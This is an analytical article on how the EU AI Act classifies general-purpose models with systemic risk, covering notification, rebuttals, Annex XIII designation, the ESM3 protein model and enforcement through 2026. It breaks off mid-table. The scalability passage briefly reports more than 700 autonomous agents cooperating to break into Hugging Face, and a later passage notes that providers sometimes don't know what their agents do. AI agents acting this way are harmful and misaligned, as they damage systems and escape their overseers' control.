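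This reading is practical, since a provider can hardly meet a two-week deadline if nobody can determine when it starts. But a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP could perform as well as the best models on the market. Article 51(1)(a) would then put it in the systemic-risk class, and under the Commission's guidelines the extra duties would apply from the moment it met the condition. Yet the presumption would not cover the model, its provider would have no notification to send, and neither the provider nor the AI Office would have an official score for determining that it had entered the class. In practice, the Commission would have to notice the model and designate it.

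DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Epoch puts just under the training-compute threshold, shows how such a case can arise. It would have had high-impact capabilities on its release if the margin on Epoch's index were 15 points, but not if it were five. Because the Commission hasn't set a margin, DeepSeek can't settle the question by testing the model.

The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a provider in this position still carries some legal risk. The Commission seems unlikely to fine a provider for failing to notify while it says that only compute triggers that duty. It could conceivably bring a case for neglecting the systemic-risk duties, but it would first have to prove that the model's capabilities matched those of the most advanced models, and there is no agreed way to measure this.

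### The position in late 2026

The Digital Omnibus did not amend Article 51 or 52. The Commission's consolidated text, current to 27 July 2026, when the Omnibus entered into force, marks no changes to either article and still sets the training-compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. No delegated act had changed that threshold by then.

The Digital Omnibus probably also left Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, unchanged. The main changes listed in A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) concern other matters, such as staff training in AI and the delays for high-risk systems. The Commission can also amend the annex by delegated act under Article 52(4).

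In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex. The note made a review of the compute threshold a priority for 2026 and gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. He expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the following months.

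These reports don't rule out a draft prepared since April. Even an act adopted in November 2026 would normally not take effect until February 2027.

The guidelines of July 2025 have no fixed review date. The Commission promised to revisit them when practical experience or developments in technology and the market make it necessary. Its AI Act Service Desk still lists them under the same title beside Articles 51 and 52, which suggests they remain in use, though the Commission could have made minor revisions without changing the title.

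The order of priorities in the February note affects models below the compute threshold. If the Commission raises the threshold first and leaves benchmarks for later, more models with frontier-level capabilities will fall outside the presumption, and nothing else will require their providers to notify the Commission.

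## How a provider notifies a model and contests its classification

A provider about to cross the compute threshold must notify the Commission, and can argue in the same notification that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. Article 52(1) to (3) of the AI Act sets out this procedure, and paragraphs 30 to 42 of the Commission's guidelines give most of the detail.

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a language model in the EU with 200 billion parameters, trained on 16 trillion tokens. Pre-training will take about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Later training and private synthetic data will add about 4 × 10^24, for a total of 2.3 × 10^25. The company expects the model to be useful but clearly less capable than the best ones.

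### The estimate and the two-week deadline

Recital 112, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that providers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the compute threshold, because they allocate computing resources well in advance. The European Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after making the estimate.

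If the company finishes its estimate on 1 March 2027 and wants to start pre-training on 1 April, it has to notify by 15 March, before the model exists. Uncertainty about the estimate doesn't change this, since the model would be well above the threshold even if the estimate were 30% too high. The working paper that preceded the guidelines didn't cover notification in detail, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two documents by the law firm Orrick.

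If the company had planned to use 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, it would not have had to notify yet. It would still have to monitor its compute, even after release, because later training by the same provider counts towards the same model. If it decided in 2028 to use another 10^24 FLOP to improve the model, the planned total would exceed the threshold and the two-week notification period would start.

The duty to notify concerns models "to be placed on the EU market", according to the European Commission's FAQ. A company that trains a model purely for research should therefore have nothing to notify, but the position is less clear for a company that hasn't decided whether to release its model. A model kept in-house may also have to be notified, because the Commission treats internal use as placing on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others.

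A provider cannot delay the extra duties for systemic-risk models by failing to notify the Commission. The Commission can fine the provider for not notifying and can decide on its own to classify the model as a systemic-risk model, in which case the duties apply from the moment the model met the capability condition.

### What the notification contains

A notification centers on the provider's compute estimate, reported to two significant figures. The provider also describes how it arrived at the estimate, including any approximations. The invented company would report 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, give its parameter and token counts, and explain what it assumed about later training that it hasn't planned in detail.

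A provider would send its notification through EU SEND, the platform that the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page prescribes for confidential documents. An authorised representative can file on the provider's behalf.

The guidelines do not list benchmark scores among the contents of a plain notification. The Commission therefore learns how much computation a model will take, but it may learn little about what the model can do unless the provider contests the classification or reports on the model later.

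### The case a provider can make

Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that, "exceptionally", its model presents no systemic risk although it meets the capability condition. Read literally, this is an odd fit for the invented company, which wants to argue that its model won't meet that condition. The European Commission accepts the argument anyway, reasoning that systemic risks are by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without such capabilities can't present them. This reading is sensible, because otherwise a provider could never contest the presumption on the facts, and it would operate as a fixed rule.

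The company could instead concede the capabilities and deny the risk. Existing or planned safeguards don't count for this purpose, so it can't rely on its intention to block dangerous requests. Its best argument is about capability. Under paragraph 35 of the guidelines, providers should include the information they have about achieved or expected capabilities, and the Commission strongly advises them to add anything else relevant. The right-hand column below shows how the invented company might use each item.

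| Evidence named in the guidelines | Possible use by the invented company |
|---|---|
| Actual or forecast benchmark results, for example from scaling analyses | Forecast scores well below those of the best models on the market |
| Architecture, number of parameters and number of training examples | An older design that gets less out of the same compute |
| Data curation and training techniques | Much of the data consists of text in small languages, with little training in step-by-step reasoning |
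| Input and output modalities | Text only |
| Expected tool use | The model will not run code or search the web |
| Expected context length (how much text the model can take in at once) | Too short for long documents or large programs |

The technical details help the Commission judge whether the scores show what the provider claims. A model that does poorly on its own may do much better once it can run code. If the provider forecasts scores without tools but expects customers to connect tools to the model, the forecast will understate what the model can do for those customers.

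Under Article 52(2), in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider presents its arguments "with its notification", so the invented company has until 15 March to prepare its case. The only real scores it can offer come from smaller or older models. A provider that crosses the threshold by training an existing model further is much better placed, because it can test the existing model.

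### How far benchmark forecasts can be trusted

In a scaling analysis, a developer trains several small models in the same way, measures how their scores rise with compute, and extends the trend to the planned model. Suppose the company's test models score 40% on a benchmark at 10^22 FLOP, 48% at 10^23 and 56% at 10^24. Each tenfold increase in compute adds eight points. The planned model uses 23 times as much compute as the largest test model, which is about 1.36 tenfold steps, so the forecast is:

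56 + 8 × 1.36 ≈ 67%

If the best models on the market score 80%, the company seems to have a good case. But a straight line is a simplification, because scores can't exceed 100% and often stay near chance before they climb.

Developers have made some good forecasts of benchmark performance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. In Meta's paper on Llama 3 (2024), the forecast for Llama 3.1 405B on a set of school science questions was only slightly too low. But the companies chose to publish these examples, and OpenAI also described a task on which larger models had been getting worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

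Broader studies have found benchmark scores harder to predict. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI extrapolated scores across a tenfold increase in compute. His forecasts missed the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, by about 6 percentage points. On individual tasks in the wider BIG-Bench collection, they missed by an average of 18 points. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined existing data and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could completely change the trend.

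For the invented company, it therefore matters a lot whether its 67% is the result for one task or the average of many. The 13-point gap to the best models is about twice Owen's error for a broad average but less than his error for a single task. The company is also extrapolating across a factor of 23 rather than 10. Owen's figures are average errors, so individual forecasts can miss by much more.

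A forecast based on pre-training compute can also miss gains made after pre-training. In the JRC's compute study, extra training raised the small model's score by 23 points. A similar gain would take the invented model from 67% to 90%, past the current leaders. Using more compute when a model answers can also raise scores. A forecast that leaves out both effects will tend to be too low, which favours a provider that wants to keep its model out of the systemic-risk class.

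Forecasts still have some value as evidence. A provider could strengthen its case by forecasting many benchmarks, stating a range for each, and including its earlier forecasts alongside the scores the finished models got. The guidelines don't call for any of these steps. They also let the provider choose the benchmarks, so a provider that tests on fifty can submit only the ten on which its model looks weakest.

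### A high standard of proof, and compute again

The provider bears the burden of producing evidence. Under paragraph 37 of the guidelines, the European Commission will assess whether the provider's arguments are sufficiently substantiated and "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The paragraph doesn't define "manifestly" or set a numerical threshold for it, such as a minimum distance from the leading models.

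Article 52 itself requires only "sufficiently substantiated" arguments. The stricter wording in the AI guidelines, that the arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question, has a precedent in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on very large online platforms. That law applies the same standard to companies that contest their status as "gatekeepers", but a company that meets it may then get a full market investigation. The AI guidelines describe no second stage, so the provider apparently has to meet the standard in its first filing, with whatever evidence exists at that point.

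The law firm DLA Piper describes the criteria as "qualitative and discretionary" and says it is hard in practice to prove that unexpected abilities have not appeared and will not appear later. This is a serious problem for a provider that has only planned its model. If "manifestly" is read strictly, hardly any forecast would be good enough, and a provider would have a realistic chance of success only if its model was far behind the leading models.

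Under paragraph 39, when the Commission assesses a rebuttal, it will again consider how much compute the model uses, including how far the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This makes the provider's task even harder, because the compute that triggered the presumption also weighs against the provider's argument that compute is misleading in its case.

It is reasonable to consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, because the presumption depends only on whether it does, and a model at 50 times the threshold is more likely to be at the frontier than one at 1.1 times. Compute is also one of the few things about a model that anyone knows with some confidence before training. But a scaling analysis already uses compute to predict scores. If the Commission accepts the company's analysis and then treats 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP as separate evidence against the company, it counts compute twice.

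The strength of the company's case also depends on what the model's compute is compared with. Paragraph 39 allows the Commission to consider whether a model's compute is typical of the most advanced models at the time, and how far it exceeds the fixed threshold. Suppose the leading models in 2027 have each taken 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The invented model would have used less than a twentieth of that, which supports the company's case, but still more than twice the threshold. As training runs grow, the distance from the threshold becomes a weaker indicator of whether a model is at the frontier. The Commission would do better to rely on the comparison with current models, and to give compute little weight once it has reliable scores for the finished model.

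### The Commission's decision

If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision letter. The provider has the right to respond and to see its file, subject to the protection of business secrets. Both rights come from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments. Because a rejection is a formal decision addressed to the provider, the provider could ask the EU's General Court to annul it.

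Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the Commission's decision, whereas the Digital Markets Act gives it 45 working days from receiving complete information to name a gatekeeper. The Commission has more detailed rules for its other powers over AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page describes a regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, on how the Commission evaluates models and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, providers facing a fine should submit succinct written observations within a period the Commission sets. The page doesn't list rebuttals among the regulation's subjects, so the Commission's general rules of procedure and the few paragraphs in the guidelines seem to be a provider's only guidance on the rebuttal procedure.

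Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the extra duties, so a long wait is harder on the provider than on the European Commission. Under the Commission's FAQ, the duties begin when the model meets the compute threshold. The hypothetical model will reach it after using about 43% of its planned compute, before anyone can test the finished model. Under the guidelines, the duties begin when the model meets the capability condition. This is closer to the Act's wording, but no one could tell which day of a training run that happens on.

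### After a rejection or an acceptance

If the Commission rejects a provider's challenge, the model's classification as a systemic-risk model is confirmed, and the provider's duties apply from when the model met the condition for classification rather than from the date of the decision. A provider that had delayed its risk assessment in the hope of winning would already be in breach.

An acceptance takes effect only when the Commission informs the provider. The invented company would be free of the extra duties from that day, but under the guidelines' wording it would have owed them until then. A prudent provider would therefore comply while contesting, which reduces the benefit of contesting. If it succeeds, it is still relieved of the extra duties for the rest of the model's life, and an open-source provider can also regain its exemptions from documentation duties.

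The acceptance is provisional in practice. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision have changed or will change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under the separate criteria in Annex XIII.

If the company forecasts a score of 67% and the finished model scores 82%, above the market leaders' 80% at the time of notification, the company would clearly have to notify again. This partly solves the problem of unreliable forecasts, because an inaccurate forecast doesn't settle a model's status permanently. But it works only if somebody tests the finished model thoroughly, and a provider whose arguments were accepted no longer has the Article 55 duty to do so. If the model is open-source, outsiders can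 at least download it and test it themselves.

The opposite error is harder to correct. The Commission might reject the company's arguments in April 2027, and the finished model might then turn out to be even weaker than forecast. The guidelines don't describe a way to reopen a rejection, and the six-month reassessment is only for designated models. The Commission could presumably reconsider on its own initiative, but the company can't count on it.

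Letting a provider submit measured scores after training, whatever the Commission decided based on the forecast, would be fairer and would give the Commission better evidence. This would add little work, since providers of systemic-risk models have to evaluate them anyway.

### No rebuttal on the public record

Neither a provider's rebuttal nor a Commission decision on one appears to have become public by early December 2026, 16 months after the duty to notify began to apply. In its account of the first year, the European Commission mentions the duty to notify, information received from providers and technical talks with them, but it doesn't give the number of notifications or mention any rebuttals.

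A provider may have contested its classification without making that public. Rebuttals contain details about architecture and training that companies keep secret, and a developer has little commercial reason to announce that its new model is not among the most advanced. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. If the list were complete, the absence of a model known to be far above the threshold would suggest that the Commission had accepted its provider's arguments.

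Without published decisions, providers have no examples of what "manifestly" means, which benchmarks the Commission finds persuasive or how much forecast error it tolerates. They still can't safely wait for clarification. Mätzler infers from the AI Office's first requests for information that the office expects providers to have already checked their models against the systemic-risk criteria.

Providers are likely to contest classifications. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) warns that the Commission could be "inundated" with models above the compute threshold, although lawmakers meant the systemic-risk class for the most powerful ones. If the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, more of these models will be far less capable than the leading ones, and more of their providers will have a plausible rebuttal. The AI Office would then have to judge benchmark evidence one model at a time. Even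 short anonymised summaries of its decisions, stating which benchmarks were used and how far the model trailed the leading ones, would help later applicants without exposing trade secrets.

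## How the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII

The European Commission can classify a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk by its own decision, which the Act calls designation. Designation matters most for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, whose providers do not have to notify the Commission under its reading of the Act.

### Two kinds of designation

Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII. Under Article 52(1), it can also designate a model whose provider did not give the required notification.

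When a provider's extra duties start depends on why the Commission designated its model. Under paragraph 46 of the European Commission's guidelines, a provider owes them from the moment it learns of an Article 52(4) decision. If the provider failed to notify the Commission, it owes them from the moment the model met the capability condition. Suppose the Commission designates two models on 1 June 2027 and informs both providers that day. It designates the first under Article 52(4) for having equivalent capabilities, so that provider's duties start on 1 June. The second model passed 10^25 FLOP on 10 January and its provider did not notify the Commission, so that provider has owed the duties for almost five months.

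The paragraph gives the first provider no transition period, even though that provider may not have expected to need a risk assessment. The provider should still get some warning, because the right to be heard before an adverse decision applies here too.

Article 52(1) may cover more models than the guidelines suggest. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may designate any model "presenting systemic risks of which it has not been notified", whether or not the provider broke a duty to notify. The guidelines mention only providers that broke that duty. On that reading, the Commission could designate a model just under the compute threshold, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only under Article 52(4).

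Designation under Annex XIII is also more favourable to the provider, which can later ask for a reassessment. Article 52(5) doesn't offer this to a provider that failed to notify the Commission. That provider has also missed the chance to send a rebuttal with its notification, but it could still ask the General Court to annul the decision.

Equivalent impact is harder to determine than equivalent capabilities. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) attributes systemic risks to the most advanced models and to "other models that have an equivalent impact". The Act has no common scale for a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do, and its impact, which depends on how many people it affects and how badly.

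### The seven criteria

As enacted in 2024, Annex XIII requires the Commission to take seven criteria into account. It mostly leaves the measurements open.

| Criterion | What the AI Office could measure |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | All parameters, or only those active for each token |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Number of tokens; share of duplicated or low-quality text |
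| (c) Training compute | FLOP, or an estimate based on the cost, duration or energy use of training |
| (d) Input and output modalities | Performance compared with the best models of the same kind, such as video generators |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities | Scores on many tasks, ability to learn new ones, autonomy, scalability, and results with tools |
| (f) Reach in the EU's internal market | Registered business users established in the EU |
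| (g) Registered end users | User accounts, with duplicates removed |

The first three criteria overlap because, for many language models, (a) and (b) largely determine (c). If the Commission treated low figures on all three as separate reasons against designation, it would count much the same fact three times.

These criteria are also least useful for models below the compute threshold, where designation matters most. Such a model will usually look unremarkable on all three, even if distillation or better training methods have made it as capable as the leading models. Data quality is a partial exception because it can explain why a small model performs so well, but it has no agreed unit of measurement.

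Criterion (c) is useful when a provider doesn't disclose its compute. At Erben and colleagues' rate of roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, a training run that cost $28 million would suggest about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Chip prices vary too much for this to be more than a rough indication.

### Thresholds for each modality

Criterion (d) refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each modality, meaning each kind of input and output, such as text, images or video. This changes which models the Commission compares. An image generator that would score far below the best language models on a general benchmark might match the best image generators.

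The Annex doesn't set any of these thresholds. For video, the AI Office could measure how often viewers mistake generated clips for real ones. If they do so 70% of the time for the best model and 64% of the time for another, someone still has to decide whether the second is close enough to the first. The Annex also doesn't specify whether a model that handles several modalities must meet one threshold or all of them.

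A threshold tied to the state of the art would also miss some harmful models, such as those behind the sexualised fake images that Hacker and colleagues cite. The Commission could designate such models only on the basis of their impact, and only if they count as general-purpose.

The Commission can specify and update the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act under Article 52(4), so it could set a threshold for each modality without lawmakers having to amend the Act. It would need to update these thresholds often or define each one as a margin behind the best models in that modality.

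### Benchmarks, autonomy and tools

Criterion (e) comes closest to a direct test of capability. It covers how many tasks a model can do without additional training and how well it adapts to new ones. To count tasks, the AI Office could give a model 200 varied tasks and record how many it completes to a set standard. To test adaptability, the Office could give the model a few worked examples or a small amount of training and measure the improvement.

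Testing a model's autonomy requires longer tests, and METR's time horizon is one possible measure. A ten-hour horizon indicates more autonomy than a ten-minute one, but the Annex doesn't specify how much autonomy counts towards designation.

Tool access can change a model's benchmark result considerably, for example from solving 30% of a set of programming problems to solving 65% once it can run its code and correct mistakes. Providers don't control every tool customers add later, so the AI Office would need to test with tools customers are likely to use, including ones the provider doesn't supply.

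The Annex doesn't define scalability either. One sensible reading is how much more a model can do when it runs in many copies. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, shows why scalability matters. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), more than 700 autonomous agents based on two OpenAI models worked together to break in during a test. A benchmark that gives one copy of a model one problem at a time measures very little of what many copies can do together.

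### The presumption at 10,000 business users

Criterion (f) contains the Annex's only numerical threshold. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market because of its reach once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

This presumption has a narrower effect than the one based on compute, which classifies a model as posing systemic risk unless the provider rebuts it. Having 10,000 business users satisfies only one of seven criteria, and the Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model.

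The threshold of 10,000 business users is low, at about 0.03% of the EU's more than 30 million businesses. The Digital Markets Act uses the same figure in its presumption for gatekeepers, but that presumption also requires 45 million monthly end users in the EU and applies only to very large companies. If 10,000 business users were enough for designation, many widely sold models of middling ability would qualify.

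It's also unclear whom to count, a problem that a separate JRC study on measuring reach discusses. Suppose a cloud company with 50,000 business customers in the EU adds a model to its catalogue. If "made available" means that customers could use the model, it passes the threshold on the first day, perhaps before anyone has tried it. An open-weight model that people download without registering might have no registered users, however popular it is. A software company that builds a model into an app for five million people could count as a single business user.

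Criterion (g), the number of registered end users, would capture some of that wider reach, but it comes without a threshold.

### Weighing the criteria

Recital 111, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria. Neither the recital nor the Annex assigns weights, and there is no cut-off for benchmark scores.

Two hypothetical models show how much discretion this leaves the Commission. Model A took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, performs almost as well as the best models and has 400 business users. Model B took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, performs far worse than the best models and has 60,000 business users. The Commission could argue that A has equivalent capabilities and B has an equivalent impact. It could also designate neither, on the grounds that A reaches few people and B can do little harm.

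The case for designating A is stronger. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and A could gain users quickly after the Commission assesses it. The Commission should have to identify a harm that B's reach makes serious before designating it, because popularity alone is weak evidence of danger. EU courts usually review complex technical assessments for clear errors and adequate reasons, so a well-reasoned decision on either model might survive a challenge.

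### Qualified alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel must have reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions in Article 51 for systemic-risk status.

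A majority of the panel's members must support an alert, or at least 31 of 60, under a 2025 implementing regulation quoted in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The text on ai-act-law.eu requires the panel to name a contact point at the provider and describe the facts and its reasons. The panel can include information it has gathered itself, such as test results for an open-weight model. It can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work from a provider.

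Article 52(4) mentions only alerts based on the first ground, a concrete risk. Benchmark results showing that a model matches the leaders would fit the second ground better. This mismatch probably makes little difference to designation, because the Commission can use the panel's evidence to designate a model on its own initiative. An alert doesn't require the Commission to designate a model.

### Requests for information and model evaluations

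Article 91 lets the Commission request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The technical documentation would give the AI Office evidence on several Annex XIII criteria.

If the answers aren't enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* gives a second ground for evaluation, to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, and can request access to the model through an API (a connection that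 lets other software use the model) or to its source code.

The second ground applies only to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", so on its face the AI Office can't use it to find out whether an unclassified model belongs in that class. The Office could use the first ground to check whether the provider has broken a duty, but a provider of a model below the compute threshold may not have had a duty to notify.

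An alert from the panel may solve this problem. After receiving one, the Commission can use its powers under this part of the Act "for the purpose of assessing the matter", which can include assessing whether a model meets the conditions in Article 51. Alerts therefore have a practical use even though the Commission can designate models without them. The problem hardly arises with open-weight models, because the AI Office can download and test them like anyone else.

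### Reassessment after six months

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Article 52(4) must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission has to consider the request but can decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

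The most obvious new reason a provider could give is that other models have improved. If the Commission designated a model on 1 March 2027, its provider could first ask for a reassessment on 1 September. A model that was three points behind the leader on Epoch AI's capability index in March would be about ten points behind by then if the best score keeps rising by about 14 points a year. The Act doesn't rule out this argument, which fits a test based on the most advanced models.

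Much of the other evidence won't change, and the number of users may rise. The provider would need to persuade the Commission that lower relative capability outweighs this.

The guidelines provide no such exit for a model that entered the class through the compute presumption. So if two models are equally outdated, the one that used less compute could leave the class while the other stayed in.

### The case of ESM3

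*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) applies the Act to ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of the information about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function, and the model predicts the rest. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters and can be downloaded, while the two larger versions are available only through the developer's service, which includes safety filtering.

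The paper argues that ESM3 should be subject to the systemic-risk duties, although it concludes that the Act doesn't currently regulate the model in a meaningful way. The paper's evidence covers some of the Annex XIII criteria much better than others.

| Criterion | Evidence in the paper | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 1.4 billion in the smallest version, 98 billion in the largest | Weak for the open version |
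| (b) Training data | 771 billion tokens | About a twentieth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B |
| (c) Training compute | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP | About a tenth of the compute threshold |
| (d) Modalities | Uses biological sequences, which Annex XIII gives as an example; published research presents it as a frontier protein model | The strongest evidence |
| (e) Capabilities | Performs several protein tasks and might help with four of seven steps towards a biological attack | Relevant, but without benchmark scores or experiments |
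| (f) and (g) Users | No user numbers | Unknown |

The paper attributes the compute figure to the smallest version, which looks like a mistake. The usual approximation gives a far lower result for one pass through the data:

6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The small model would have needed about 165 passes through all the data to reach 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest version would have needed between two and three, so the figure is probably for that version. If so, training the open version, which worries the researchers most because anyone can run it, took well below even the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

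The evidence on risk is also tentative. Qureshi and colleagues judged from the model's documentation that ESM3 could make the design, learning, building and weaponisation steps of an attack easier. They call these ratings subjective and untested. They also acknowledge that researchers disagree about the danger, and cite Peppin and colleagues, who found that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. To establish equivalent capabilities or impact, the Commission would want to know how much more people can achieve with ESM3 than with older protein software.

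Even with better evidence on risk, the Commission might not be able to designate ESM3, because it may not be a general-purpose AI model. Only general-purpose models can be classed as systemic-risk models, and the Annex XIII criteria don't remove that requirement. ESM3 doesn't process or generate human language, and it doesn't turn text into images or video, so it doesn't meet the Commission's indicative criterion for general-purpose models. It also resembles the guidelines' examples of models outside the rules, such as those of weather and physical systems.

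The researchers respond by citing Recital 98, which treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, as displaying significant generality. They also argue that protein design, structure prediction and functional annotation could count as a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's guidelines leave some room for this, because a model that doesn't meet the indicative criterion can still be general-purpose if it is general enough.

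Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, which gives their argument some support, since lawmakers evidently had biology in mind. But a broad language model can also process such sequences, so the example doesn't show that lawmakers meant to include specialised protein models. If tasks within one scientific field counted as general, it would also be hard to exclude a weather model that produces many kinds of forecast. The objection is therefore strong, and under the current guidelines it probably defeats the case for designation.

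Qureshi and colleagues think the easiest short-term remedy is designation under a broader reading of the Act, preferably together with new guidelines. The Commission would do better to change the guidelines first, because EU courts expect it to follow its own published policy or explain why it did not. A more durable remedy would be to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate dangerous specialised models directly. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest using other laws, such as export controls on biological software. None of these measures could recall copies of the open version that people have already downloaded.

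### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission has begun to use its investigative powers, but no designation appears to be public as of early December 2026, nor does the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the scientific panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began. The AI Office appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser.

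Sources disagree about when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler gives 24 August, and Mondaq gives 29 August. The AI Office more likely sent them on the earlier date. The 29th was a Saturday, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend, so the later date is probably when they were announced.

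The reports also differ on how many companies received which questions. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen as saying the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models and the copyright questions to about 20. Mondaq gives a figure of more than 30 for the copyright requests alone, while Boursorama gives the same figure for all the requests. Virkkunen's numbers suggest that this figure is closer to the total.

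Virkkunen's figure of about ten companies for the safety requests may indicate how broadly the Commission defines the frontier. It is close to the 11 developers within 15 points of the leader on Epoch AI's September scores, and well above the two within five points. But the Commission hasn't published its selection method, and it may simply have chosen companies with models above the compute threshold.

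By early November the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers. It sent follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. According to ECO, Virkkunen told reporters that the companies do report incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. She also said the Commission could open investigations. If providers can't always keep track of their agents, their reports are a weak basis for judging autonomy under criterion (e).

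The Commission is preparing to rely less on such reports. It is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. These tests could supply the evidence for a designation, although the Commission would still have to decide what score is high enough.

The lack of a published list is harder to explain than the lack of designations. Article 52(6) sets no deadline for the list, but it covers every systemic-risk model, including those classified through the compute presumption. The exception for trade secrets could justify leaving out a model still in training, but it is a poor reason to withhold the name of a model that anyone in the EU can already buy. With a list of released models, companies building on them would at least know which ones carry the extra duties.

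## A proposed benchmark index for high-impact capabilities

The Commission has not adopted a benchmark score for deciding which models have high-impact capabilities. The most detailed suggestion is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, by three outside experts (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025). It combines a model's results on several benchmarks into a single capability index and compares that index with a reference model's. A model that scores at least as high as the reference would count as having high-impact capabilities.

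The Joint Research Centre published the proposal on 10 October 2025 in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which contains six studies by a pool of 15 experts. The proposal reflects its authors' opinion, not Commission policy, and they leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51. The Joint Research Centre (2025) nevertheless expected the collection to inform policy work under the Act.

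### Choosing the benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest five criteria for a benchmark:

- It should be widely accepted. Signs of this include more than 100 citations, or developers using it to compare leading models.
- It should measure general abilities or add a skill that the other benchmarks don't cover.
- It should not be saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Their rule is that a benchmark is saturated once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the ceiling.
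- All its questions should be public if providers are to run it themselves. The regulator could keep hidden test sets as a check.
- It should be affordable. As rough limits they suggest $1,000 in fees for using a model of similar quality, or three days' work for one skilled person.

The regulator would have the final say, perhaps with advice from a group of experts in several disciplines.

Some of these criteria conflict. A benchmark needs time to collect 100 citations, and the longer its questions are public, the more likely it is that developers have trained on them, deliberately or not. The criteria therefore favour well-known tests near the end of their useful life.

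The proposed index has six benchmarks. The question counts for the first three come from Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* and *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* pages and from Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* page.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Size |
|---|---|---|
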